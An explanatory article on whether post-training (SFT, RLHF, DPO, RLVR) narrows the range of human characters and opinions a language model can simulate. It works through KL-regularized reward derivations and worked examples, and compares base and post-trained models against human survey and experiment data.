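# Does post-training narrow the range of human characters a language model can simulate?

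## What a base model can voice, and three ways the range could shrink

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers first train the network to predict an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. This phase, called pretraining, produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, writes code and carries out tasks. A base model will continue a document in the voice of a Victorian clergyman or of a teenager on a gaming forum, depending on how the document begins. An assistant mostly answers in one helpful, even-tempered voice, whoever is asking. It is an open question whether post-training destroys the other voices, leaves them intact but stops them from appearing, or does some of each.

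Here, a character is a speaker that a model can simulate, with a voice, opinions and dispositions. A model's repertoire is the set of characters it can simulate convincingly when the context calls for them.

### Predicting text by many authors

A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far (the context), it outputs a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

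During pretraining, the penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose 70 percent of the writers who reach a certain point in an argument go on to agree and 30 percent object. A model that always predicts agreement incurs a large penalty in the other 30 percent of cases, so the training objective favours giving objection a probability of about 30 percent.

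Those frequencies depend on who is writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a sentence that introduces the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, but to predict the rest of the sentence well, a model needs to be able to predict what else someone who does believe it would probably think.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the idea down as a mixture. Let *c* be the context, *u* the next utterance and *z* the state of a possible speaker, including beliefs, mood and goals. Then

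$$p(u \mid c) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid c)\; p(u \mid c, z)$$

The probability of an utterance *u* is a sum over possible speakers. Each term is the probability, given the context, that a particular speaker is talking, times the probability that this speaker would say *u*. (Kang and colleagues use an integral because speakers differ by degrees, but the sum expresses the same idea.) *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) had earlier applied this form to the hidden "concept" behind a document. It proved, for a simplified kind of training text, that more examples in a prompt concentrate the probability on the right concept, as long as the concepts differ enough from one another.

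Andreas's paper also contains a toy case that can be worked by hand. Equal numbers of three types of author write an encyclopedia, with one author per article. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Assume for simplicity that the two sets are equally large and share nothing. Before the first line, each type has probability 1/3. Suppose the first line is an A proposition. That rules out a B-type author. An O-type author spreads the same probability over twice as many propositions, so was half as likely as an A-type author to write this one. The odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of the A-type, and the probability that the next line is also an A proposition is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. After five A propositions in a row, the odds are 32 to 1. A single B proposition at any later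 point would rule out the A-type and leave only the O-type.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without telling it who wrote them. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type with 98 percent accuracy. This is about the best possible accuracy after five propositions, under the simplifying assumption above, because an O-type author will sometimes write five from the same side by chance. When Andreas set the network's internal state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89 percent of the time. So the network had learned to encode the author type without labels, and setting its internal state could make it write mostly as an A-type author.

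Real text is much messier than this, and Andreas claims only that real models encode approximate and partial versions of a writer's beliefs and intentions. The same paper cites less artificial evidence. Researchers had trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews with the star ratings removed, and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. Fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

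A context rarely limits a model to one possible speaker. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the answerer never picks an object and only has to keep each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, a different object may appear that fits the earlier answers equally well. Kang and colleagues conclude that because a few demographic labels fit a vast number of possible people, two runs from the same labels can produce people who contradict each other without any error in the model. A long first-person life story narrows the possibilities much further.

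### How developers make an assistant

A base model can already serve as a crude assistant if we give it a script in which a helpful assistant has answered several questions and let it write the next reply. The script changes only *c* in the formula, whereas post-training changes the model itself, usually in three steps.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The penalty is the same as in pretraining, but the model now imitates a narrow selection of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which set the pattern for later assistants, used demonstrations written by hired labelers. Current recipes rely on answers from other models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one recipe in full, for an open family of models from the Allen Institute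 for AI. The smaller of the family's two "Think" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, learned from about 2.3 million examples. About 72 percent of these concern mathematics, science or code, and only about 4 percent start from the two collections of ordinary chat prompts. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, supplied most of the answers. The developers also filtered the data by content, for instance removing reasoning in which Chinese characters or Chinese political values appeared too often.

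Preference training comes next, and rewards whichever of two answers to the same prompt a judge prefers. In the 2022 method, a separate reward model learns from labelers' comparisons to score answers so that the difference between two scores equals the log odds that a labeler would prefer one answer to the other. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to give answers that score high, and the whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs. Olmo 3 Think used about 200,000 pairs, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026).

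The last step is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes correct attempts more likely. The Olmo developers ran this step on about 105,000 prompts, including some general conversation that no program can mark right or wrong.

Pretraining penalizes a model whenever it gives low probability to what a minority of writers say. Post-training has no such penalty unless someone has deliberately put varied speakers into the data, and the mathematics of reward gives further reason to expect the model to concentrate on a few voices. Some narrowing of ordinary output is therefore likely, though this does not settle which other voices the model can still produce.

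### The persona selection model

The best-known account of how post-training affects a model's range of characters is the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out in *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026). In this account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate diverse characters based on the people, fictional figures and AI systems in its data. Post-training then refines the model's version of one character, the Assistant, which is the one users mainly deal with.

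The account is more than a metaphor, because it predicts how training on one behavior affects others. A training example raises the probability of the kind of character who would give that answer. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then said that the United States has 38 states, though the researchers hadn't trained it on the number of states. The bird names had made a nineteenth-century speaker more probable, and such a speaker could have given that number.

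Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several predecessors. *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguished the simulator, which works like a law of physics, from the simulacra, the temporary characters it produces. Since the model's objective is only to predict, it can simulate agents with any goals, including opposite ones. Andreas supplied the more formal argument about authors a few months later. Shanahan and colleagues added the language of role-play and warned against looking for a real speaker behind the roles, since in their view a base model has no authentic voice of its own.

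The persona selection model implies less about what happens to the other characters than it may seem to. *The persona selection model*, a short companion piece from Anthropic, where the theory's three proponents work, says the Assistant is refined "roughly within the space of existing personas". This claim is about where the assistant character comes from, and it would be true even if everything else in that space decayed during training. Marks and colleagues go further in places, citing studies of model internals as evidence that a larger space of characters survives and that cues in the context can still bring those characters out, but they are unsure how complete their account is.

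Kang and colleagues describe the same step more pessimistically. They argue that after post-training, the personality part of *z* is largely independent of *c*, so the model shows much the same personality whatever the context suggests about the speaker. On Marks and colleagues' account, a suitable context should still bring out another character. Experiments can address this empirical disagreement only if researchers specify which kind of loss they are measuring.

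### Three meanings of "erosion"

The mixture formula helps separate the three ways the range could shrink. *R$^2$A* (2026) splits a model's behaviour into selection, meaning which character the context and any explicit description pick out, and realization, meaning how the model behaves once a character is in place. Selection can fail by default or when a character is requested. Realization can also fail, which would be a deeper loss.

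**Default narrowing** means that answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one voice or view. Researchers can test for it by asking a model the same question many times and comparing the answers. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 models at each stage of training. A measure of how many distinct answers the 16 contained fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished assistants. A drop like that is good evidence of default narrowing on an open question about values, but it may not be on a school mathematics problem. The base model solved such problems 56 percent of the time and the Think model 93 percent, so some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. Even clear default narrowing doesn't show what the model would write if someone asked for a different speaker.

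**Loss of steerability** means that the model no longer takes on a stated view or character when told to, or when given examples of it. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models a description of a task and a few examples, often one person's answers to a survey, and scoring their predictions of the next answer. It compared base and post-trained versions from three model families, using whichever of three prompt formats worked best for the post-trained models. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly raised it in 7. The result is persuasive because there was no similar decline on eight ordinary tests of knowledge and skill that also put examples in the prompt. On those, post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in only 2. The post-trained models could still use examples to do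 a task, but the examples were less effective at overriding their default predictions of what a person would say.

A weaker response to one label would not show a general loss of this kind. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much 57 attributes of a described character changed a model's answers on three tasks. In Olmo 3, SFT strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 attribute-task combinations, but the contrasts between genders shrank on all three tasks. Someone who had tested only gender would have concluded that the model was becoming harder to steer. A stronger response to a label is also not necessarily more faithful, because the model may be producing a caricature.

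**Loss of the underlying representation** means that the model no longer contains what it would need to produce the character. In latent survival, by contrast, the character no longer appears in ordinary use, but the model could still produce it. A failed prompt cannot distinguish the two, because a different prompt might work. Evidence for real loss would be that every method of recovering the character fails: description, examples, direct intervention on the network's internal activity, and a small amount of retraining that quickly revives the character in a model known to have kept it. Even these failures together would not be conclusive.

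Evidence against loss is easier to get. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took directions in base models' internal activity that correspond to character traits and added them to the activity of the post-trained versions, where they still pushed the output toward those traits. If post-training had erased the representations and built new ones, the old directions should have had little effect. But a trait is much less than a whole character, and a model could keep every trait of a sceptical farmer from Ohio while losing the ability to combine them.

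### Who needs which part of the range

The distinction matters to social scientists who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents, and to developers who use them as simulated customers to train other models. Most of them tell an assistant to play a described person, a practice that Kang and colleagues blame for stereotyped answers with too little natural variety. If only the default has narrowed, a richer description should fix much of this. If steerability has been lost, simulation may need base models instead. Kang and colleagues recommend base models, but concede that they sometimes wander off the subject and lose track of a speaker's intentions in long conversations.

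An assistant with a narrow default can still serve users who disagree with one another, provided each user can steer it away from that default. Sorensen and colleagues give the simple example of someone who wants an email in their own style, and the harder one of a model meant to represent the spread of opinion in a whole population. That model must express minority views in roughly the right proportions, which requires more than being able to voice them on demand.

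The hope that assistants will stay human-like depends mostly on the representation. Anthropic describes human-like behaviour as a default that pretraining provides, and Marks and colleagues expect an assistant built from familiar human traits to be easier to predict and inspect. An assistant that always uses the same voice could still fulfil that hope if the voice draws on what the model learned from human text. Anthropic leaves open whether the voice would still do so after much heavier post-training.

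## Why optimizing for reward concentrates a model on few voices

A reward model or a checking program scores one answer at a time, and the score doesn't depend on which voice the model used in its other answers. Training on these scores alone therefore favours whichever voice scores best. Developers often counter this with a KL penalty, which lowers the training score as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually its starting point. A short formula gives the model that maximizes reward minus this penalty, and therefore the share of answers each voice would have in that model.

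### The objective and its solution

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions *P* and *Q* over possible answers *y*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping *P* and *Q* generally changes the result.

Fix a prompt. Let π₀ be the reference model, π the model in training and *r(y)* the reward for answer *y*. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the objective as

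$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here beta is the pressure: the larger it is, the weaker the tie to the reference model. (Many papers write β where this formula has 1/β, so a small beta in those papers is a large one here.)

To solve it, multiply everything by beta, which doesn't change which model is best, and write out the KL term:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\beta r(y) - \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] = -\sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}$$

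The denominator on the right is not yet a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, *Z*, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

The objective is now log *Z* − KL(π‖π\*). Since *Z* doesn't depend on π, the objective is highest when the KL term is zero, which happens only when π = π\*. Lambert calls π\* the "reward-tilted reference" in the course lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. Under π\*, each answer's probability is its old probability multiplied by the exponential of beta times its reward, then rescaled.

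Suppose a reference model answers a neutral question bluntly 60 percent of the time, warmly 30 percent and formally 10 percent. The rewards are 0, 1 and 0.5, respectively, and beta is 4.

| Voice | Before | Reward | Multiplier | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 60% | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Warm | 30% | 1 | 54.6 | 16.4 | 92% |
| Formal | 10% | 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.74 | 4% |

The blunt voice, originally the most common, has almost disappeared. Its reward of 0 doesn't necessarily mean that blunt answers were bad. Only the differences between rewards affect the result, because adding the same amount to every reward cancels out in *Z*. At a beta of 1, the three voices would end at about 38, 52 and 10 percent. At a beta of 10, the model would give a blunt answer about once in 11,000 responses.

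Answers in one voice differ in quality, so a voice's multiplier is the average of the exponential over the reference model's answers in that voice. This average depends heavily on the best answers. With beta at 4, a voice that always earns a reward of 0.6 has a multiplier of 11, while one that earns 0 half the time and 1 the other half has a multiplier of about 28, despite its lower average reward.

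### When the prompt asks for a blunt voice

The table shows narrowing when the prompt doesn't request a voice. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so it also covers prompts that do. Suppose the prompt asks for a blunt reviewer, and the reference model writes bluntly 98 percent of the time and warmly the other 2 percent. If the reward still favours warmth by 1, the products are 0.98 for blunt and 0.02 × 54.6 = 1.09 for warm. The trained model then uses the warm voice about 53 percent of the time, despite the request.

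If the judges instead reward staying in role, so that on this prompt the blunt answer earns 1 and the warm answer 0, the blunt voice rises above 99.9 percent. The method and the pressure are the same in both cases, but the first model lost much of its steerability and this one gained a little. Whether reward training damages steerability therefore depends on what it rewards when a prompt asks for a role. A developer might never decide this deliberately, because a reward model trained on ordinary questions, where people liked warmth, could also score warm answers higher in role-play.

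Even in the bad case, a stronger prompt should help. The reward gap multiplies the odds in favour of warmth by about 55, so the trained model will still be blunt most of the time if the reference model favours the blunt voice by more than 55 to 1. The prompt above produced odds of only 49 to 1. If a fuller description or a few examples raised them to 999 to 1, the trained model would be blunt about 95 percent of the time. On this account, steerability weakens gradually, which fits what Sorensen and colleagues found with examples in the prompt.

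### How a slight majority grows

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a question on which 51 percent of labelers prefer the first of two answers. The difference in reward between the answers is the log odds that labelers prefer the first, which here is log(51/49), or about 0.04. Without a KL penalty, the model with the highest average reward always gives the first answer, because giving the second even occasionally would lower the average.

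With the penalty, the odds of the first answer are the reference model's odds times (51/49) to the power of beta. If the reference model is evenly split and beta is 1, the trained model reproduces the 51–49 split. At a beta of 10, it gives the first answer 60 percent of the time, and at 100, 98 percent of the time.

Setting beta to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because reference models are rarely evenly split. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30, but the model chooses apples 90 percent of the time. A reference model that already favours apples by 80 to 20 would produce this result, because multiplying odds of 4 to 1 by odds of 7 to 3 gives about 9 to 1. A perfect reward model would not help, since the extra imbalance comes from the reference model. The bias can also favour the minority. If the reference model favours oranges by 80 to 20 and people's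 preferences stay the same, the trained model chooses apples only 37 percent of the time.

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which the reference model's probabilities are so uneven that the trained model almost entirely ignores one side. To look for this unevenness in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, they generated two answers to a prompt and compared their probabilities. In most pairs, one answer had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. This is weak evidence about opinions, because the probability of an exact wording shrinks with every added token, so long answers tend to have much lower probabilities than short ones. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is part of the cause. The probability of a view is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to express it, and could be much more even across views than across individual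 answers.

A 51–49 split could come from two groups of people who want different things, or from one group that finds the answers almost equally good and chooses nearly at random. Pooled comparisons look the same in both cases. In the first case, amplification stops the model from giving the answer that almost half the public prefers, while in the second it only makes the model consistently choose an answer that everyone finds slightly better.

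### Why some researchers call the collapse designed

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lost variety is often caused by π\* itself, the distribution that training aims for. A mode is a peak in a distribution, and mode collapse is the loss of all but one or a few. People commonly blame the training procedure for exploring too little or stopping in the wrong place, but when π\* is narrow, a better optimizer would only match it more exactly.

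Part of the argument is that the odds between two answers grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low weight on the KL penalty, which corresponds to a beta of 1,000. At that beta, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The beta of 4 in the worked example has a much weaker effect, at least where rewards run from 0 to 1.

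Equal rewards are common in RLVR, where an answer either passes or fails. Training multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so a correct solution that is rare relative to other correct solutions in the reference model stays just as rare relative to them, whatever the value of beta.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want good solutions to be about equally likely. But it is close to ideal for someone who hopes to keep the mixture of voices that a model learned from human text. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that with pass-or-fail rewards, π\* approaches the reference model with its failing answers filtered out as the pressure to earn reward keeps increasing. In one example, three valid answers start at 10, 22 and 18 percent, and two invalid ones at 25 percent each. Filtering raises the valid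 answers to 20, 44 and 36 percent, which keeps their proportions to one another the same. So if a checker reads only the last line of a mathematical solution, reward doesn't directly favor any voice among the correct solutions. A voice's share would fall only if its solutions were wrong more often.

### Forward and reverse KL

An older explanation of lost variety starts from the two directions of KL divergence. Forward KL takes the target distribution as its first argument and the model as its second, and reverse KL swaps them. Suppose the target is half blunt and half warm, and a model drops the blunt voice. The forward divergence is infinite because the formula divides the target's probability for the blunt voice, one half, by the model's, which is zero. The reverse divergence is only log 2, about 0.69, because it averages over what the model writes, which is never blunt. Researchers therefore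 call forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

Pretraining and SFT minimize a forward KL, with the training text as the target. The derivation above shows that reward training with the usual penalty minimizes a reverse KL, with π\* as the target. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) attributes the reduced diversity of assistants to the mode-seeking tendency of reverse KL, and cites work that found a limited range of political views in models after RLHF.

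The contrast offers less protection than it seems to, because forward KL covers only what is in the data. Suppose a share *a* of the example answers is blunt and the model gives blunt answers a total probability *b*. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data} \,\|\, \text{model}) \;\ge\; a \log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

If *a* is above zero, the right-hand side grows without limit as *b* approaches zero, so the model must keep a blunt voice. If *a* is zero, only log(1/(1−*b*)) remains, which is smallest when *b* is also zero. So although pretraining and SFT both minimize a KL divergence in the same direction, pretraining on text by many authors preserves the blunt voice, while SFT on uniformly warm answers trains the model to drop it.

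GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the older explanation on different grounds. If a model is flexible enough to match π\* exactly, minimizing either the forward or the reverse divergence will produce that match, because both are zero there. If π\* is 92 percent warm, the model will be too. Replacing the usual penalty with a forward one changes the target, but the new target may be just as narrow. Xiao and colleagues likewise show that other divergences don't remove the reference model's bias.

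The direction of the KL divergence still matters during training. In the experiments in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), reverse KL could shift probability onto a subset of the target's categories within a few training steps, even when the model could have represented all of them. Developers stop training long before it converges, so such an early imbalance might well remain in the finished model.

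### Reinforcement learning can forget less

Two sets of experiments found that reinforcement learning erases less of a model's existing ordinary skills than SFT does, although mode-seeking alone should make it erase more.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen assistants of up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time (following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic), then tested them on other tasks. Reinforcement learning improved the trained task with little loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could match that improvement, but usually with a clear drop on the other tasks.

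To explain this, Chen and colleagues simulated a model as a curve with one or two humps, where an old hump stands for existing knowledge and training has to cover a new one. With a single hump, the textbook intuition held. By the time the model had learned the new task, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old hump under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. With two humps, it lost 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL moved the second hump into place and left the first almost untouched. Chen and colleagues consider the two-hump case the better picture of a language model, which already has many modes. In the simulation, as in much real SFT, the examples came only from the new task, so forward KL had no old material to cover.

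They trace the advantage to on-policy data, meaning answers that the model in training has just generated. These answers are already fairly probable, so each update changes the model only locally. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their comparisons.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used no KL penalty and reached a similar result with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also found that how far a model had moved from its starting point, measured as KL on the new task's prompts, was a good predictor of how much it forgot. A fitted curve explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task and 71 percent in the language models. In the toy task, they could work out which perfectly accurate labels would move the model least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that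 the choice of training answers matters more than whether the method is SFT or reinforcement learning.

Neither group measured voices. They measured forgetting with tests such as coding and common-sense questions, and a model could keep a perfect score on these while giving every answer in the same tone. Their rewards also depended on correctness, so they didn't directly reward style, as a reward model trained on people's preferences would. The results make it plausible, but don't establish, that RLVR disturbs a model's repertoire less than SFT on another model's answers. The finding about skills is also in some dispute, since Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe catastrophic forgetting, the loss of previously acquired skills, as common in RLVR.

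### Suppression, deletion and real training

As long as beta is finite, the multiplier in the formula is always positive, so π\* can give any answer that the reference model could give. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a proof that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its mathematics is right, and so is that of GX-Chen and colleagues, who seem to say the opposite, because a voice can keep a positive probability and still almost never appear. At a beta of 20, the blunt voice from the worked example would have a probability of about one in 240 million.

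A positive probability is also weak evidence that a voice has survived, because a standard language model gives every possible string some probability, including gibberish. It is more useful to know that π\* preserves proportions. If all blunt answers to a prompt earn the same reward, training makes the blunt voice rarer but leaves the relative probabilities of those answers unchanged, so it changes selection but not realization. The ideal theory thus predicts suppression, which a strong enough context could reverse, and gives no reason to expect deletion.

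Real training differs from the ideal in at least two ways. The reference model is usually the one produced by SFT, so the penalty ties the model to the range of voices left after SFT rather than the base model's range. A network also uses the same weights for every prompt, so changing its answers to one can affect its answers to others, which the formula ignores. Training that discourages bluntness on neutral questions may therefore weaken it on prompts that ask for bluntness, even if the training data included no such prompts. Consistent with this, Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training made models harder to steer on topics outside the training data.

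Dymetman shows how a limited model can go wrong even with a pass-or-fail reward. In a version of the five-answer example, the network cannot represent the filtered model but can represent two approximations of it. One nearly reproduces the right proportions and gives valid answers 93 percent of the time. The other puts 88 percent of its probability on a single answer and is valid 98 percent of the time. Once beta exceeds about 16, the second scores better on the objective. Raising beta can therefore make the trained model narrower, even though it brings the ideal solution closer to the filtered model.

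Many developers now drop the penalty altogether. According to Lambert, the recipes for GLM-5 and for Kimi K2 to K3, all large Chinese models, have no KL penalty towards a reference model. Nothing then holds the proportions of equally good answers in place. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive what happens under idealized training on reward alone. If outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ* and its reward exceeds the current average by *aᵢ*, then

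$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

In the earlier example, the blunt, warm and formal voices had shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent. If blunt and warm answers both pass a test and earn a reward of 1, while formal answers fail and earn 0, the average reward is 0.9, and blunt and warm each exceed it by 0.1. The right-hand side of the equation is then 0.06 − 0.03, which is positive, so the blunt voice gains on the warm one only because it started out more common. Sinha and colleagues call the eventual collapse unavoidable. Their equation implies that the drift slows as failing answers disappear, because the surviving voices' rewards then barely exceed the average. But in a test on a grid with four equally good regions, a standard algorithm still put most of its probability on one of them, despite a bonus for randomness.

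Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Diverse Preference Optimization*. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant to invent a random person with a first name, a city of birth and a job, and it chose the name Astrid more than 10 percent of the time. They then trained it by DPO, which has the KL penalty built in, counting any correctly formatted answer as good and any badly formatted one as bad. Because all correctly formatted answers earned the same reward, by the formula Astrid should have stayed as common relative to the other names as before. Instead, the invented people became less varied. The loss of variety was greater when the training pairs were on-policy, meaning they came from the model's own fresh answers, although such data may protect old skills.

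## Opinions and decisions compared with human data

The formula for the ideal trained model shows which voices training makes more or less likely, but not whether the trained model is less like real people than the base model was. If a base model overstates a rare opinion, training might even bring it closer to the public. Researchers can check this by giving a base model and its post-trained version surveys and experiments that people have already completed, then comparing both sets of answers with the human ones.

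### An early comparison with opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, had put to thousands of people. They recorded the probability that a model assigned to each answer letter and compared this distribution with the answers of the whole public and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move along the scale of answers to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it would move. If people answered "a great deal", a model that puts probability on "a fair amount" therefore adds less to the distance than one that puts it on "not at all".

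Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any of the nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs models was. The base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. The newest of these, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. Real Democrats disagree with one another much more. On contentious topics, the model's answers resembled the most common opinion among liberals and moderates and left out minority opinions.

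Naming a group in the prompt only slightly improved how well the models represented its opinions. Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of naming the group and kept whichever worked best for each question, but the models still represented some groups much better than others.

This was good evidence of default narrowing in one model, but weaker evidence about post-training in general. The companies had published too little about their models for an exact before-and-after comparison. The measure also favours models that spread their probability evenly across the answers, because an even spread is never very far from anyone's opinion. This is likely why ada, OpenAI's smallest model, was the closest to every income and ideological group. Ada was also the exception to the finding that naming a group helped.

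Later results make this explanation more plausible. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, measured how far different sets of answers were from those of 22 human groups on questions from the same collection. An even split across the options was 0.178 away on average. The base model Llama-2-7B was about as far away, at 0.173 to 0.195 depending on how the prompt described the group. A fresh sample of the same respondents would be only about 0.031 away. A base model can therefore look more human than an assistant mainly because it hardly favours any answer.

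### Predicting what each participant did

*Psych-201* is a harder test because it scores predictions of single responses. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one experiment, for example, the participant sees strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and presses one key for a real English word and another for an invented one. The model reads everything up to a response and predicts what the participant did next. Its loss, calculated as in pretraining, is higher when it gave the actual response less probability. A model that spreads probability evenly therefore does badly whenever people are predictable.

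The post-trained model had the higher loss in almost every pair from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Binz and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average *d* was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to handle images.

These effects are small, since researchers conventionally call even a *d* of 0.2 small. If the losses followed a normal distribution, a *d* of 0.11 would mean that a loss drawn at random from the post-trained model exceeded one drawn from the base model about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The effects are small partly because some human responses are far easier to predict than others, which makes the standard deviation large. The average assistant is not much worse at predicting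 people, but the evidence is convincing because the direction of the effect is so consistent.

However, the gap may be growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same generations, so a newer assistant could have a wider gap and still predict people better than an older one. The trend comes from a single developer, whose training methods may have changed in ways that others' did not.

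### Less random, or wrong about people?

A post-trained model might have a higher loss only because its probabilities are too extreme. Suppose 70 percent of people choose the left of two options. A model that gives left a probability of 70 percent has an average loss of 0.61. One that gives it 95 percent has a loss of 0.93, because it gives only 5 percent to the option that the other 30 percent of people choose. Both models rate left as more likely, so their top choice matches the human choice 70 percent of the time.

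Binz and colleagues used this difference as a test. If post-training had only made the models less random, their most likely choices would match human choices at least as often as before. On the experiments with a fixed set of options, post-trained models consistently matched less often, so some of their most likely choices had moved away from what people do. Lower randomness therefore can't be the only cause of the extra loss, though it could still account for much of it.

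The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that a base model predicts the shortcuts and mistakes people make when they reason, and that training it to give correct answers then overwrites those predictions. An assistant that has learned to solve a puzzle may predict that the participant will solve it too.

Studies of strategic games support this explanation but also show its limits. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. In another, a buyer decides 20 times whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, regardless of the product's quality.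 The researchers correlated the probability each model gave to a choice with the choices people made. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22.

In the first round of the same games, however, post-trained models did better, by 61 pairs to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in price negotiation and 30 to 23 in the buyer's game. From the second round on, base models did better, by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. Post-trained models also did better on games that people play only once, by 57 to 14, and on choices between two lotteries, by 62 to 28.

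The single-round games suggest a reason. Shapira and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium of each game, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Human choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, the post-trained models' predictions at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28. Post-training had moved the predictions towards equilibrium play, which helps when people play roughly that way. Equilibrium play is a poor guide to what people do after a few rounds, because they then have grudges and reputations to consider.

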